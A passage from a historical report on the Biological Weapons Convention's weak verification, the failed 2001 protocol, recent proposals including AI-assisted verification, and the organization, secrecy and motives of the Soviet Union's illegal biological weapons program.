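Mulley explained that a victim would welcome investigators onto its territory, while a country under suspicion might well refuse them entry. The British draft therefore made investigation automatic only for complaints from victims. The Soviet Union later violated the Convention by making and holding weapons. Under the British draft, a complaint about that would still have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet government had a veto.

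### The Soviet reversal

For almost two years the negotiations made no progress because the Soviet Union and its allies insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. Twelve non-aligned countries, including India, Mexico and Sweden, took the same position in August 1970, and the UN General Assembly commended their approach. The twelve also wanted verification through a combination of national and international measures. The United States would not accept a single treaty because Nixon had renounced biological weapons partly to protect the chemical arsenal.

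On March 30, 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. The *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, written that day, called this a substantial shift toward the American position. Guhin thought the Soviet government assumed that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol, because the chief Soviet delegate, A. A. Roshchin, had earlier hinted at exchanging such a shift for ratification. If so, the Soviet government miscalculated, since the Senate did not approve the Protocol until the end of 1974.

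The Soviet draft left out two provisions that the British cared about, a ban on the use of biological weapons and a power for the Secretary-General to investigate an attack. Roshchin argued that countries without the weapons could not use them, so a ban on possession was enough. A country could complain to the Security Council about a breach, but it could ask only for the Council's "consideration".

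The British tried to restore the investigation clause. Lord Lothian, a Foreign Office minister, told the conference in April that the clause was the most important deterrent to cheating in any proposal on biological warfare. He said that a government that knew investigators would come quickly after an attack could not hope to use its weapons undetected, and so would have less reason to build them.

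Several other delegations worried about the veto. Nigeria preferred the British procedure because a permanent member of the Security Council could delay or block an investigation under the Soviet one. The Netherlands proposed that experts establish the facts first and that the Council make its political judgment afterwards. Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Sweden also favored separating the two steps. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, pointed out that consultation would not work between countries on bad terms.

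They got little of this. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the conference, and on August 5 the American delegation and the Soviet bloc submitted identical drafts. Over the next few weeks other countries won a stronger promise to negotiate on chemical weapons, a reference to UN procedures in the article on consultation, and a clause on helping victims of an attack. But complaints still had to go through the Security Council. On September 28 twelve countries, including Britain, sponsored the revised text.

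In November a British member of Parliament, Greville Janner, asked whether the government would try to restore automatic investigation by the Secretary-General. Joseph Godber, a Foreign Office minister, replied that reopening the text could jeopardize the treaty, and called the text "the best available compromise in the circumstances" (Hansard, 1971). Supporters also drafted a resolution in which the UN Security Council would have recognized the need to investigate complaints of possible use urgently, but the Council never adopted it.

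### Why both governments accepted a treaty without checks

Soviet diplomats had argued for years that on-site inspection was a cover for spying, and they made the same argument about nuclear weapons. At the 1971 conference, the Soviet delegation offered to ban underground nuclear tests, but only if each country relied on its own means of detection. The refusal to admit inspectors was therefore a general policy that predated the decision to build a much larger biological program. The policy suited a government that meant to cheat, but at the time it was not good evidence that the Soviet government would cheat.

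The American position had changed completely since 1968. In the spring of 1971, Kissinger told Nixon in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification, and that every agency considered the complaint procedure adequate. He wrote that inspections could not work without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". The weapons were of questionable use anyway, and the treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted alone.

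The last of these reasons probably explains the change. In 1968 an unverified treaty would have required the United States to give up its arsenal in exchange for a promise it could not check. By 1971 the Army was about to start destroying that arsenal anyway, so even a weak promise from the Soviet Union was a gain. Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon that such an agreement was an American objective.

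American officials were right that the United States would give up almost nothing under the treaty, but they wrongly assumed that other countries would also find biological weapons of little use. On that assumption, nobody would have much reason to cheat, and weak verification would not matter much. None of the reasons Kissinger gave Nixon addressed the possibility that another government valued these weapons more highly than the Pentagon did.

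After the renunciation, the United States could also no longer offer to give up its biological weapons in return for inspections. But the Soviet government probably would not have accepted that trade, given its record on inspection, and Kissinger's memorandum suggests that the American agencies did not want inspectors in their own laboratories either.

### Why biology is hard to inspect

A country that makes vaccines has fermenters, which are tanks for growing microbes, and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Other factories use fermenters to make antibiotics and food products. A weapons program needs the same equipment and people with the same training.

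Inspectors also learn less from measuring quantities of germs than from measuring the materials of other weapons. Chemical arsenals ran to many tons, while the American stock of anthrax in 1969 was measured in pounds. Because germs multiply, an inspector who knows what a laboratory holds today still knows little about what it could hold later. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they can measure uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and have few civilian uses.

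Laboratories doing legal work also have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Drug companies want to protect valuable strains and processes. Military biodefense laboratories study which diseases their own troops are vulnerable to, and governments want to keep that secret. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of illegal work.

These problems make inspection difficult and expensive, but still useful. An arsenal large enough for war requires not only germs and fermenters but also bombs or sprayers, a place to test them, and troops trained to use them. A test range for germ bombs has no medical purpose. A vaccine plant with far more capacity than its country could need would also be suspicious. Inspectors exposed a hidden biological program in Iraq in the 1990s, although they had powers that the Security Council had imposed on Iraq after its defeat.

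### Complaints in practice

The United Nations eventually took up part of the British idea. In 1988 the Security Council endorsed a mechanism that lets the Secretary-General investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks, but not secret production of the weapons.

Members have seldom used the Convention's own procedures. In 1997 Cuba called a formal consultation under Article V, accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. The United States denied it, and the members could not reach a definite conclusion.

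No country used Article VI until 2022. After invading Ukraine that February, Russia alleged that the United States was helping to run a military biological program in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine replied that these were public health laboratories, which the Pentagon supported under a program to secure dangerous germs and detect outbreaks. UN officials said they knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine.

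Russia first called a consultation in Geneva, which ended in September without agreement. In October it complained to the Security Council and proposed that a commission of the Council's members investigate. On November 2, only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

The proposal fell far short of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. Most of the Council evidently found the Russian evidence unpersuasive. But the three countries that voted against the proposal all have vetoes, and one of them, the United States, was the accused and could have blocked even a well-founded complaint. The vote also left neutral countries without a technical finding on the allegation that they could cite, which was the problem the Dutch had wanted to avoid in 1971.

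### The protocol that failed

The end of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's biological program in 1991 persuaded many governments to try again. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes the work of VEREX, a group of experts that the Convention's members set up in 1991 to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group reported in September 1993 on 21 possible measures, which ranged from monitoring scientific publications to interviewing staff and taking samples on site. The experts concluded that combinations of these measures would strengthen the Convention, but warned that some of the technology had shortcomings.

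In 1994 the members agreed to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. Talks began in 1995 and ran to 24 sessions. Diplomats put disputed wording in square brackets, and the last version of their working text had more than 1,000 pairs. In the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, tried to break the deadlock with a compromise text. Under it, countries would have declared their biodefense programs and certain other facilities, and a new international organization would have visited some of them. Members could also have asked the organization to investigate a suspected attack or a suspicious site.

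On July 25, 2001, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the compromise. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote him on the "inherent difficulty of crafting a mechanism" for biological weapons. His government argued that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would do little to deter countries that wanted the weapons. It also feared that visits would expose secrets about American biodefense, and the drug and biotechnology industries feared losing commercial secrets.

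The chemical industry had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention a few years earlier. Nikita Smidovich, who had worked on the inspections in Iraq, attributed this partly to "historical guilt" about the industry's role in making chemical weapons. He said biotechnology companies felt no such guilt and never accepted the idea of intrusive inspections.

The American objection was partly sound, because visits to declared sites would not have found a program hidden elsewhere. But visits would have made it riskier to hide weapons work inside civilian institutes, as the Soviet Union had done, and investigations could in principle have reached undeclared sites too. The concern about secrecy was also more self-serving than it sounded, because the United States had undeclared biodefense projects of its own. These projects, including the copied germ bomb, became public less than two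 months later.

The American rejection ended the talks, but the protocol might have failed even with American support. Other major powers shared some of the American concerns, and most Western governments no longer called what they were negotiating "verification". In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and four other countries had jointly demanded a return to the working text, with all its brackets around disputed wording.

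### The working group and the AI proposal

For the next two decades the members met regularly but did not negotiate on verification. They created a small secretariat, which had three staff in 2022. According to Lele's *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), the Convention gained its 189th member in May 2025, making membership almost universal, but the means of checking compliance have barely changed.

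In December 2022 the members set up a working group to find ways to strengthen the Convention. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among the group's seven topics, along with scientific developments, transparency, and help for countries that suffer an attack. The group works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

The United States had rejected the protocol, but in September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that it would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain what information the system would analyze, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious.

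*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the use of AI to detect weapons programs or verify the Convention as largely untested and in some cases politically contentious. It found that nobody had yet used AI even to support the reports that members exchange under the treaty. It suggests that AI could be used sooner to check those reports for inconsistencies, help officials review laboratory records and sort export applications. It also warns of risks to confidentiality and human oversight, and of a system that poorer countries could not afford to run.

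AI could help review the evidence about dual-use work, much of which is scattered across scientific papers, satellite images and trade records that no small staff could read in full. Some of that evidence is public, so analysts could study it without the suspected government's permission. But a government with a secret program would leave it out of its reports and withhold its laboratory records. Software can flag a suspicious building, but someone still has to go inside to find out what is happening there. Revill and colleagues made a similar point in 2022, before the American proposal, when they wrote that the best verification technology is of little use without an accepted procedure for applying it. They recommended a new expert study of verification methods and clearer rules for consultations and complaints.

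The working group has moved slowly. Its February 2026 session made modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). In August the delegates spent much of a week in small groups. They adopted only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's draft substantive report was by then in its seventh revision.

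The group has until the end of December 2026 to finish. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the group's meeting in Geneva by video on December 7. He warned that AI could greatly increase the danger of biological weapons and urged governments to tighten controls. The members had still not agreed on any system of inspections.

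## What did the Soviet Union build in secret?

By the late 1980s the Soviet Union had 40 to 50 sites working on biological weapons and a staff of roughly 60,000. Several of its factories were ready to produce germs by the ton if a major war seemed close. The program's main scientific goal was to improve germs by genetic engineering, but it achieved much less in that area. According to Leitenberg, its stockpiles in 1990 still consisted of ordinary strains.

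### The chain of command

Soviet leaders ordered the expansion in a secret 1971 decree. Zilinskas writes that they gave high priority to biotechnology for military use and called for creating Biopreparat. Leitenberg dates the approval to the very end of that year, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Convention.

In 1972 the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, set up a secret Interagency Science and Technology Council on Molecular Biology and Genetics to supervise the research. Its members came from the Ministry of Defense, the arms industry, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. Leonid Brezhnev, the head of the Communist Party, approved the members himself, according to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999).

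The military controlled the program through the 15th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defense, which replaced the office that had run the stagnating program of the 1960s. General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor and former minister of health under Stalin, led the old office and then the new one until 1985. He was in charge of the older military institutes and the test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island. His directorate also funded and supervised Biopreparat.

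Biopreparat officially belonged to the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry, a civilian agency, but had a lieutenant general as its head. It ran about 40 research and production sites, some of which also did real civilian work.

The evidence favors 1973 as the year Biopreparat was founded, although some accounts give 1974. Bozheyeva and colleagues date the founding to a 1973 decree by the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, and Smithson agrees in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025). The leadership had ordered the organization's creation two years before the decree. Some writers may prefer 1974 because the government issued a separate, open decree that year promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

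The Ministry of Agriculture had about 10,000 people working on crop and livestock diseases at six sites. One of them, at Gvardeyskiy in Kazakhstan, was formally an agricultural research institute, but soldiers guarded it and its directors usually held high military rank.

The Ministry of Health's role is less clear. It ran a network of anti-plague institutes, which tracked natural outbreaks across the country. Smithson writes that the ministry told about a dozen institutes to look for germs that might make useful weapons. Bozheyeva and colleagues describe the anti-plague institutes as mainly civilian and defensive, although the institutes developed vaccines against germs the military had modified. The researchers could not rule out some offensive work, because senior scientists moved between the institutes and the weapons program. Igor Domaradskij, the interagency council's deputy chairman,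 had earlier run two anti-plague institutes.

Other parts of the government supported the program. Five institutes of the Academy of Sciences did research for it, and the Ministry of Trade secretly bought equipment and laboratory animals. The Ministry of Justice provided special courts and lawyers so that legal disputes at the institutes stayed secret.

### How large was it?

Estimates of the number of sites depend on what the writer includes. Leitenberg's figure of 40 to 50 covers research, development and production facilities in all the ministries, but not the island test site. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 more under civilian cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* gives about 50 centers, including those that did only part of their work for the program.

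The staff figures are less reliable. Most come from Ken Alibek, a military doctor who rose to be Biopreparat's first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992. Alibek (1999) told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and that Biopreparat made up over half of the program. If so, the whole program employed fewer than 64,000 people.

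*The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) puts the program's total staff at some 60,000. Smithson puts it at about 65,000, with roughly 30,000 in Biopreparat, 15,000 under the 15th Directorate and 10,000 in agriculture, which leaves 10,000 elsewhere. She cites Alibek's memoir for those three figures, so her total is not an independent check on his.

Most of these 60,000 people were not weapons scientists. The total includes technicians and support staff. In 1991, about 800 people worked at Stepnogorsk, a Biopreparat plant in Kazakhstan, of whom 17 were scientists with doctorates and 100 were researchers.

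### How the program stayed secret

Much of what Biopreparat said about itself was true, and that was its best cover. Its factories made medicines and veterinary products and sold some of them abroad.

Scientists joined without knowing what the work was for. Recruiters offered the best graduates jobs studying subjects such as how bacteria cause disease. The newcomers noticed heavy security around nearby buildings and an odd rule against talking to colleagues in neighboring laboratories.

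Smithson describes four levels of clearance. At the second level, officials told scientists that their research would help defend the country against an aggressive American program. One man threw up within minutes of his briefing. Scientists did not learn that the work was offensive until the third level, and at the fourth they heard details of particular weapons. Even then, few knew everything that went on in their own institute.

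The KGB also held mandatory briefings, which every former weapons scientist interviewed for Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history of the program had attended. Officers said that the United States was doing offensive research and that the Soviet Union must do the same. Some of the scientists found this a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas adds that the program was classified more highly than nuclear weapons because the Soviet Union was about to join a treaty banning biological weapons and could not admit to having any.

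Many of the scientists lived in closed towns that did not appear on maps. They were well paid and had access to special shops and holidays that other citizens could not get. Very few could travel abroad. Many objected to the work but believed they could not leave without severe consequences, and Soviet censorship meant they could not take their objections to a newspaper.

The guarded factory outside Stepnogorsk officially made fertilizer, but a historian from the town recalls in Eurasianet's *Kazakhstan's Stepnogorsk* that she and many of her neighbors suspected it of making biological weapons. Residents could not publish their suspicions.

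### Stepnogorsk and the plants built for war

The Soviet program relied heavily on mobilization capacity, meaning plants that the government kept ready to start production before a war. Across the whole program, Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight of these plants, which together could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Bozheyeva and colleagues count six in Biopreparat alone.

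Because germs decay in storage, a country with standby plants could keep fewer weapons on hand, leaving it less to hide, and make fresh ones when it expected to need them.

Construction at Stepnogorsk began in 1982. The plant took over anthrax work from Sverdlovsk, where an accident in 1979 had killed dozens of people and drawn foreign attention. Specialists and equipment moved from Sverdlovsk between 1984 and 1987. Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, became director at the end of 1983. The site had 25 buildings. A civilian biotechnology plant named Progress served as its cover and supplied its heat and electricity.

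Staff at Stepnogorsk tested ways to mass-produce agents and wrote the production instructions. They also developed some vaccines, medicines and herbicides. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* repeats a common estimate that the plant could have made up to 300 metric tons of anthrax in about ten months. The plant never ran at full capacity, but the estimated output far exceeds the 200-odd pounds that the United States had in stock in 1969.

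The Convention bans agents and weapons but does not mention factories, so an empty plant was not clearly illegal. The plant at Stepnogorsk was clearly illegal because its staff were developing weapons there. It had buildings for turning germs into weapons and a chamber for testing munitions on animals. A fertilizer or vaccine maker needs neither, so inspectors who got inside would have had little trouble telling what the plant was for.

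In 1989 the government decided to convert some of the production lines to human insulin and mothball the rest, but the Soviet Union broke up first. American contractors later dismantled the plant. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, calls it the world's largest anthrax production facility.

### What the scientists had achieved by 1990

Biopreparat's secret research program was code-named Ferment. According to CISSM's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the 2012 history, it aimed to use genetic engineering to develop strains that had never existed in nature. The scientists wanted germs that existing medicines and vaccines would not stop and that doctors would find hard to recognize. A parallel program, Ekology, dealt with animals and plants.

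Accounts differ on how far the genetic engineering work got. Leitenberg writes that by 1990 the Soviet Union had proven 13 agents, along with the means to deliver them, but that no genetically engineered agents had reached the stockpiles. Smithson, who relies heavily on Alibek and other former program scientists, writes that the military turned some antibiotic-resistant strains into weapons and produced one of them every year. She agrees that the most ambitious projects, which combined features of different germs, had not reached production when the money ran out in 1991.

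Leitenberg's account of the stockpiles is probably more reliable than Alibek's. He drew on several scientists and on Communist Party papers, and he knew Alibek's account when he rejected parts of it. But nobody outside the Russian military has seen an inventory, so the disagreement may last.

On either account, the effort produced modest results. Zilinskas lists nine agents that the Soviet military had turned into weapons before the expansion and 15 afterward, but four of the 15 attack only livestock. So after two decades of work, the number of agents for use against people had risen from nine to 11. These totals do not reflect improvements to existing agents, which took up much of the scientists' time. Still, they suggest that the program's buildings and staff grew much faster than its range of usable weapons.

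### How reliable are the sources?

Alibek gave the fullest account, in congressional testimony and in *Biohazard*, his 1999 memoir with Handelman. Thomas Monath, a former leading biodefense specialist for the U.S. Army, told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that Alibek's revelations provided the first real information about the program's scope. Alibek became one of the most influential voices behind American decisions to spend billions of dollars on protection against anthrax, smallpox and other diseases. He also worked for companies in the field, so he had an interest in making the threat sound large, which is a reason to check his claims but not to dismiss them.

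Some of Alibek's claims have not held up well. Smithson reports that the CIA and the Department of Defense concluded he had exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union made or could make each year, although Americans who later visited the production plants were astonished by their capacity. Alibek had run one of those plants, so he was better placed to know what it could produce than how much agent the army kept in its bunkers. Smithson also repeats an account, drawn partly from Alibek's memoir, of germ warheads on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that no such system was ever completed.

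It is also unclear how much Alibek was allowed to know. Smithson writes that he was one of the few people with access to information about the entire program, which seems to conflict with how little Biopreparat's managers could learn about the high command's decisions. Both can be true if Alibek knew what the institutes were doing but heard about military planning only indirectly.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen scientists from the program for their history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Carus (2014), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of their history, notes that most were bench scientists and their managers. These scientists could describe their own laboratories in detail, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas could compare their accounts. But the scientists could only repeat what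 military colleagues had told them about why the government wanted the weapons or how it meant to use them. Smithson's interviews with more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists and visits to 16 of the sites are the best independent support for the general picture.

The third main source, and the strongest evidence about the leadership, is a set of Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, which researchers obtained in 2006. Leitenberg says they show "with absolute certainty" that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, knew of the illegal program. But the documents begin 15 years after the decision to expand it. Leitenberg also says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, so the documents are better evidence of what Soviet leaders were told than of what the army was doing.

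According to the documents, by November 1986 officials were discussing destroying the stockpiles while planning to keep the rest of the program. Smithson, citing Alibek's memoir among other sources, writes that Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar plan in the winter of 1987 to develop new agents and build two more production plants. Both accounts could be true, because a government with enough standby factories could destroy its old weapons, the most incriminating evidence, and lose little.

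Large gaps remain in what is known about the program. Carus points out that the 2012 history has nothing on the laboratories that served the intelligence agencies or on the Ministry of Agriculture's projects, and that it identifies several programs only by code name. He finds it hard to believe that so large an effort produced only the two kinds of weapon the history describes. Others may still be secret, or the program may have been better at research than at making weapons. The Russian government now denies that an offensive program existed, and its military institutes are closed to outsiders.

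### Deaths inside and outside the laboratories

In July 1971, before the expansion, the research ship *Lev Berg* crossed the Aral Sea with a 24-year-old fisheries technician on board. Soon after returning home to the port of Aralsk, she fell ill with smallpox and infected her brother. The Soviet Union had not had a case in ten years. Ten people caught the disease, and three of them died. Officials quarantined the city and vaccinated more than 50,000 people (Tucker 2002). They did not tell the World Health Organization, although an international agreement required it.

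The doctors who investigated did not know the army was testing biological weapons on Vozrozhdeniye Island. They thought the virus had come from Afghanistan, where smallpox still occurred, and that the technician had caught it in a port where the ship stopped. Their report stayed secret until Bakyt Atshabar, the director of a disease research center in Kazakhstan, gave it to American researchers in late 2001.

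Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories who analyzed the report, argued instead that the army had tested a smallpox weapon on the island around July 30, and that the wind had carried the virus to the ship while the technician was working on deck. Atshabar agrees that the island was the most likely source. He says the disease could have traveled from Afghanistan only through other Soviet republics, and none of them reported any cases. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since the authorities did not report the Aralsk cases to the outside world either.

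Better evidence came from Pyotr Burgasov, a retired general who had held a senior post in the program. In 2001 he told a Moscow newspaper that a smallpox test had caused deaths in Aralsk after a research boat came within 15 kilometers of the island, according to RFE/RL. He did not give a year, and no record of the test has appeared. Rigdon and Fricker, in a study of the outbreak, call the evidence for a weapons test circumstantial. A test is still the most probable cause of the outbreak, because Burgasov had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed his own service.

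The doctors' report, written shortly after the outbreak, dates it to 1971 and records three deaths. It is a better source than Zilinskas, who later gave the year as 1972 and the toll as five. If a test caused the outbreak, it did not violate the Convention, which did not yet exist.

Accidents also killed people who worked in the program. Nikolai Ustinov was a scientist at Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute near Novosibirsk. In the spring of 1988 he pricked himself with a needle that carried Marburg virus, which causes a severe hemorrhagic fever. Vector had no antiserum, and he died on April 30. Smithson reports that the pathologist who performed the autopsy may also have died of the infection. Tucker and Zilinskas do not mention this, but they describe another Vector researcher who caught the virus about two years later and survived.

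According to Alibek, scientists recovered the virus from Ustinov's organs and found it more powerful than the strain they had been using. In 1990 the Ministry of Defense approved it for the arsenal under the name Variant U, after Ustinov.

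## Why did the Soviet Union break the treaty it signed?

The Soviet Union probably broke the Convention because its leading biologists and the general in charge of germ warfare stood to gain from a large new program, and because the leadership thought it could keep one secret. Nobody can prove this, because the decrees that founded the program remain secret. Zilinskas can date the decision only to between 1969 and 1971. The officers who ran the program have said nothing about it except to deny that it existed or was offensive.

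In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed former Soviet strategists at length about how they had planned for war, but the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the two volumes of results. Zilinskas attributes this to secrecy so strict that only a few people on the General Staff knew of the program. He and Leitenberg spent more than a decade on their 2012 history but, according to the Federation of American Scientists, could not determine why the Soviet government wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

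Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, so a Soviet decision before then could not have been a response to him. The clues suggest that the decision came later. The proposal that seems to have started the expansion dates from 1970 or early 1971, and Leitenberg places the leadership's approval at the very end of 1971. By then American and Soviet diplomats had already submitted identical drafts of the Convention. If Leitenberg is right, Soviet leaders approved the program knowing that they were about to sign a treaty banning it. The treaty did not bind them until March 1975, so they had more than three years to change their minds.

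### Ovchinnikov's offer

Yuri Ovchinnikov was a chemist who studied proteins and other compounds from living things. Most Soviet scientists thought Communist Party work was a waste of time, but he joined the party in 1962, while in his twenties, and rose in science and politics at the same time. In 1970 he became a full member of the Academy of Sciences and won the Lenin Prize. Soon afterward he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo.

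Ovchinnikov knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind under Lysenko, and he had many contacts in the West, where scientists were taking the first steps toward genetic engineering. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, the institute director who defected in 1989, Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 and urged it to apply the new biology to weapons. He asked for a long, expensive commitment like the state's earlier effort to build nuclear weapons.

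Pasechnik heard about this memorandum from friends at the Academy but never read it, and at least one detail seems to have gone wrong in the retelling. Ovchinnikov supposedly modeled the memorandum on a letter that a physicist sent to Stalin in 1938, proposing a nuclear weapons program in secret cities. The date looks too early, since chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission only in December of that year.

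Ovchinnikov is supposed to have explained his reasoning by saying that nobody on the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Serguei Popov, a former weapons scientist, gave this version in 2005. *The Wall Street Journal* had printed another in 1984, with vaccines and a virus in place of the drugs and the weapon. Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal, but the story was in print five years before Pasechnik defected, so former weapons scientists did not make it up later to excuse themselves.

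Better evidence comes from Joshua Lederberg, an American geneticist who met Ovchinnikov in Moscow in June 1985. Lederberg recorded that Ovchinnikov had won Brezhnev's personal backing to modernize Soviet biology, partly to overcome the damage Lysenko had done. Ovchinnikov spoke of medicine and agriculture but, as would be expected, did not mention weapons. In 2013 the director of Ovchinnikov's old institute also credited him with winning over the leadership, but called the result a "biosecurity" effort, consistent with the Russian government's position that the work was defensive.

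Most of the weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone else to win support for the program. Several said he wanted political power and money to hand out to the scientists he favored, and had no interest in biological weapons as such. Carus accepts this account, in which biologists used the army's interest for their own ends. So does Wellerstein (2012) in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a historian's notes on a talk Leitenberg gave that July. Both depend on the same research, so neither independently confirms the account.

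The interviews may overstate Ovchinnikov's role, because biologists would have heard much more about a biologist's part in the decision than about what the generals said to one another. Still, this kind of ambition explains a good deal. The open decree of 1974 also funded the civilian side of Soviet biology.

It does not explain why the leadership agreed, especially as Ovchinnikov had so little evidence to offer. The first published experiments that joined DNA from different sources appeared in 1972, probably after the leadership had decided. Officials who could not judge the science had to take his word that it would produce weapons.

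### Smirnov's problem

Brezhnev's support would not have been enough, because the Politburo left military decisions to the Ministry of Defense. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist, recalled that Brezhnev disliked the subject of war and trembled when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brezhnev gave his minister of defense a free hand. Ovchinnikov therefore needed an ally in the military, and he found one in General Yefim Smirnov.

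Smirnov had become known in the Second World War for evacuating about 100,000 wounded soldiers from Kharkov in empty trains and trucks before the Germans took the city. Stalin decorated him and later refused a request from Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, to arrest him. By the late 1960s Smirnov had been in charge of germ warfare for about 15 years. Domaradskij, who knew him, called him "our apologist for biological warfare".

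Some of Smirnov's colleagues wanted to get rid of the program, complaining that it was not solving any problems. Nixon's decision may have helped them at first, because the American government had concluded that its own biological weapons were of little military use.

Smirnov's colleagues objected to what the old weapons could do, and genetic engineering let him promise them different ones. This may be why Zilinskas describes a faction that thought the program useless but also writes that probably nobody on the General Staff opposed getting new weapons from modern biology.

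Smirnov could also say that the Americans were ahead. In November 1970 the lead article in *Military Review*, a journal of the U.S. Army's staff college, speculated about weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Such an article in a Soviet military journal would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Soviet officers may have assumed the same about an American one. Zilinskas also thinks Smirnov saw a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals accused the United States of research on "genetic weapons". It came out about six years too late to influence the decision, but the generals cited Pentagon budget papers from 1963 and 1970, which Smirnov could have known about in time.

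No record has emerged of what Smirnov told the General Staff, and Zilinskas often uses "probably" in his account of it. The evidence against Smirnov is circumstantial. He believed in biological weapons, his program was in danger, and after the reorganization he commanded a much bigger one.

The same interests would help to explain why the program continued after the Convention took effect in 1975. Wellerstein, who found no convincing military purpose for it, considered whether bureaucrats, scientists and generals had simply kept the funding going, but he doubted that this was the whole answer. The Polish publisher of Alibek's memoir replied on Wellerstein's blog that it was the obvious explanation. He wrote that Soviet officials could safely spend money without results, but put themselves in danger if they tried to end a project that had run for decades. He had no inside knowledge, but his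 argument fits a program whose managers kept building for 20 years without settling how to use the weapons against their main enemy.

### The United States, China and détente

Soviet generals had both the United States and China to worry about. Around 1970 the General Staff thought that the balance of power, which Soviet officials called the "correlation of forces", heavily favored the United States. American missiles and the systems that controlled them were better. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought along their border in 1969, and Danilevich recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. In April 1970 two senior Soviet officials told Americans that their country would eventually have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal, even if this meant using nuclear weapons.

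Zilinskas has tried to work out how the Soviet Union would have used biological weapons in a war. A full nuclear war would probably have left the Soviet Union worse off than the United States, but an epidemic among the American survivors could have slowed their country's recovery. In a war with China, biological weapons might have offset China's huge population. Many of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed named China as the target, but they were guessing.

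The Soviet military's weapons do not fit the American half of this theory. Leitenberg found that they could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. One of Wellerstein's readers suggested that bombers might have got through after nuclear strikes had wrecked American air defenses, but this does not solve the problem of range. A better reply is that in 1971 the generals may have hoped for a germ warhead for long-range missiles, which Soviet engineers tried to develop before giving up.

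Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that the remaining possible targets, Europe and China, must both have been intended, since the weapons could reach them. According to Wellerstein's notes on the 2012 talk, however, the Soviets were apparently not thinking of using them on the Chinese. Leitenberg's written testimony deserves more weight than someone else's notes, but he inferred the targets from the weapons' range, not from a war plan.

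Fear of an enemy is also a poor explanation for a secret program. Biological weapons could have deterred an American or Chinese attack only if the other side knew that the Soviet Union had them. Zilinskas recognizes that the Soviet government gave up this benefit by keeping the program secret. It could still hope to surprise an enemy with diseases that no enemy had prepared for. The General Staff's worries are therefore better evidence that it wanted an advantage in war than that it wanted protection.

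The pursuit of advantage would also explain why Brezhnev could expand the program while improving relations with the United States. He is supposed to have told the Politburo in 1971 that "we communists have to string along with the capitalists for a while". The Soviet Union would take Western credits and technology, continue its "massive military programs", and return to a more aggressive policy by the mid-1980s. Zilinskas thinks the biological program suited this strategy well.

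The quotation comes from an article in a CIA journal. Brezhnev was answering colleagues who opposed détente, so he had reason to sound tough. If the quotation is genuine, it shows that he saw no conflict between signing agreements with the West and arming against it. It does not show that he had thought about biological weapons, because he does not mention them.

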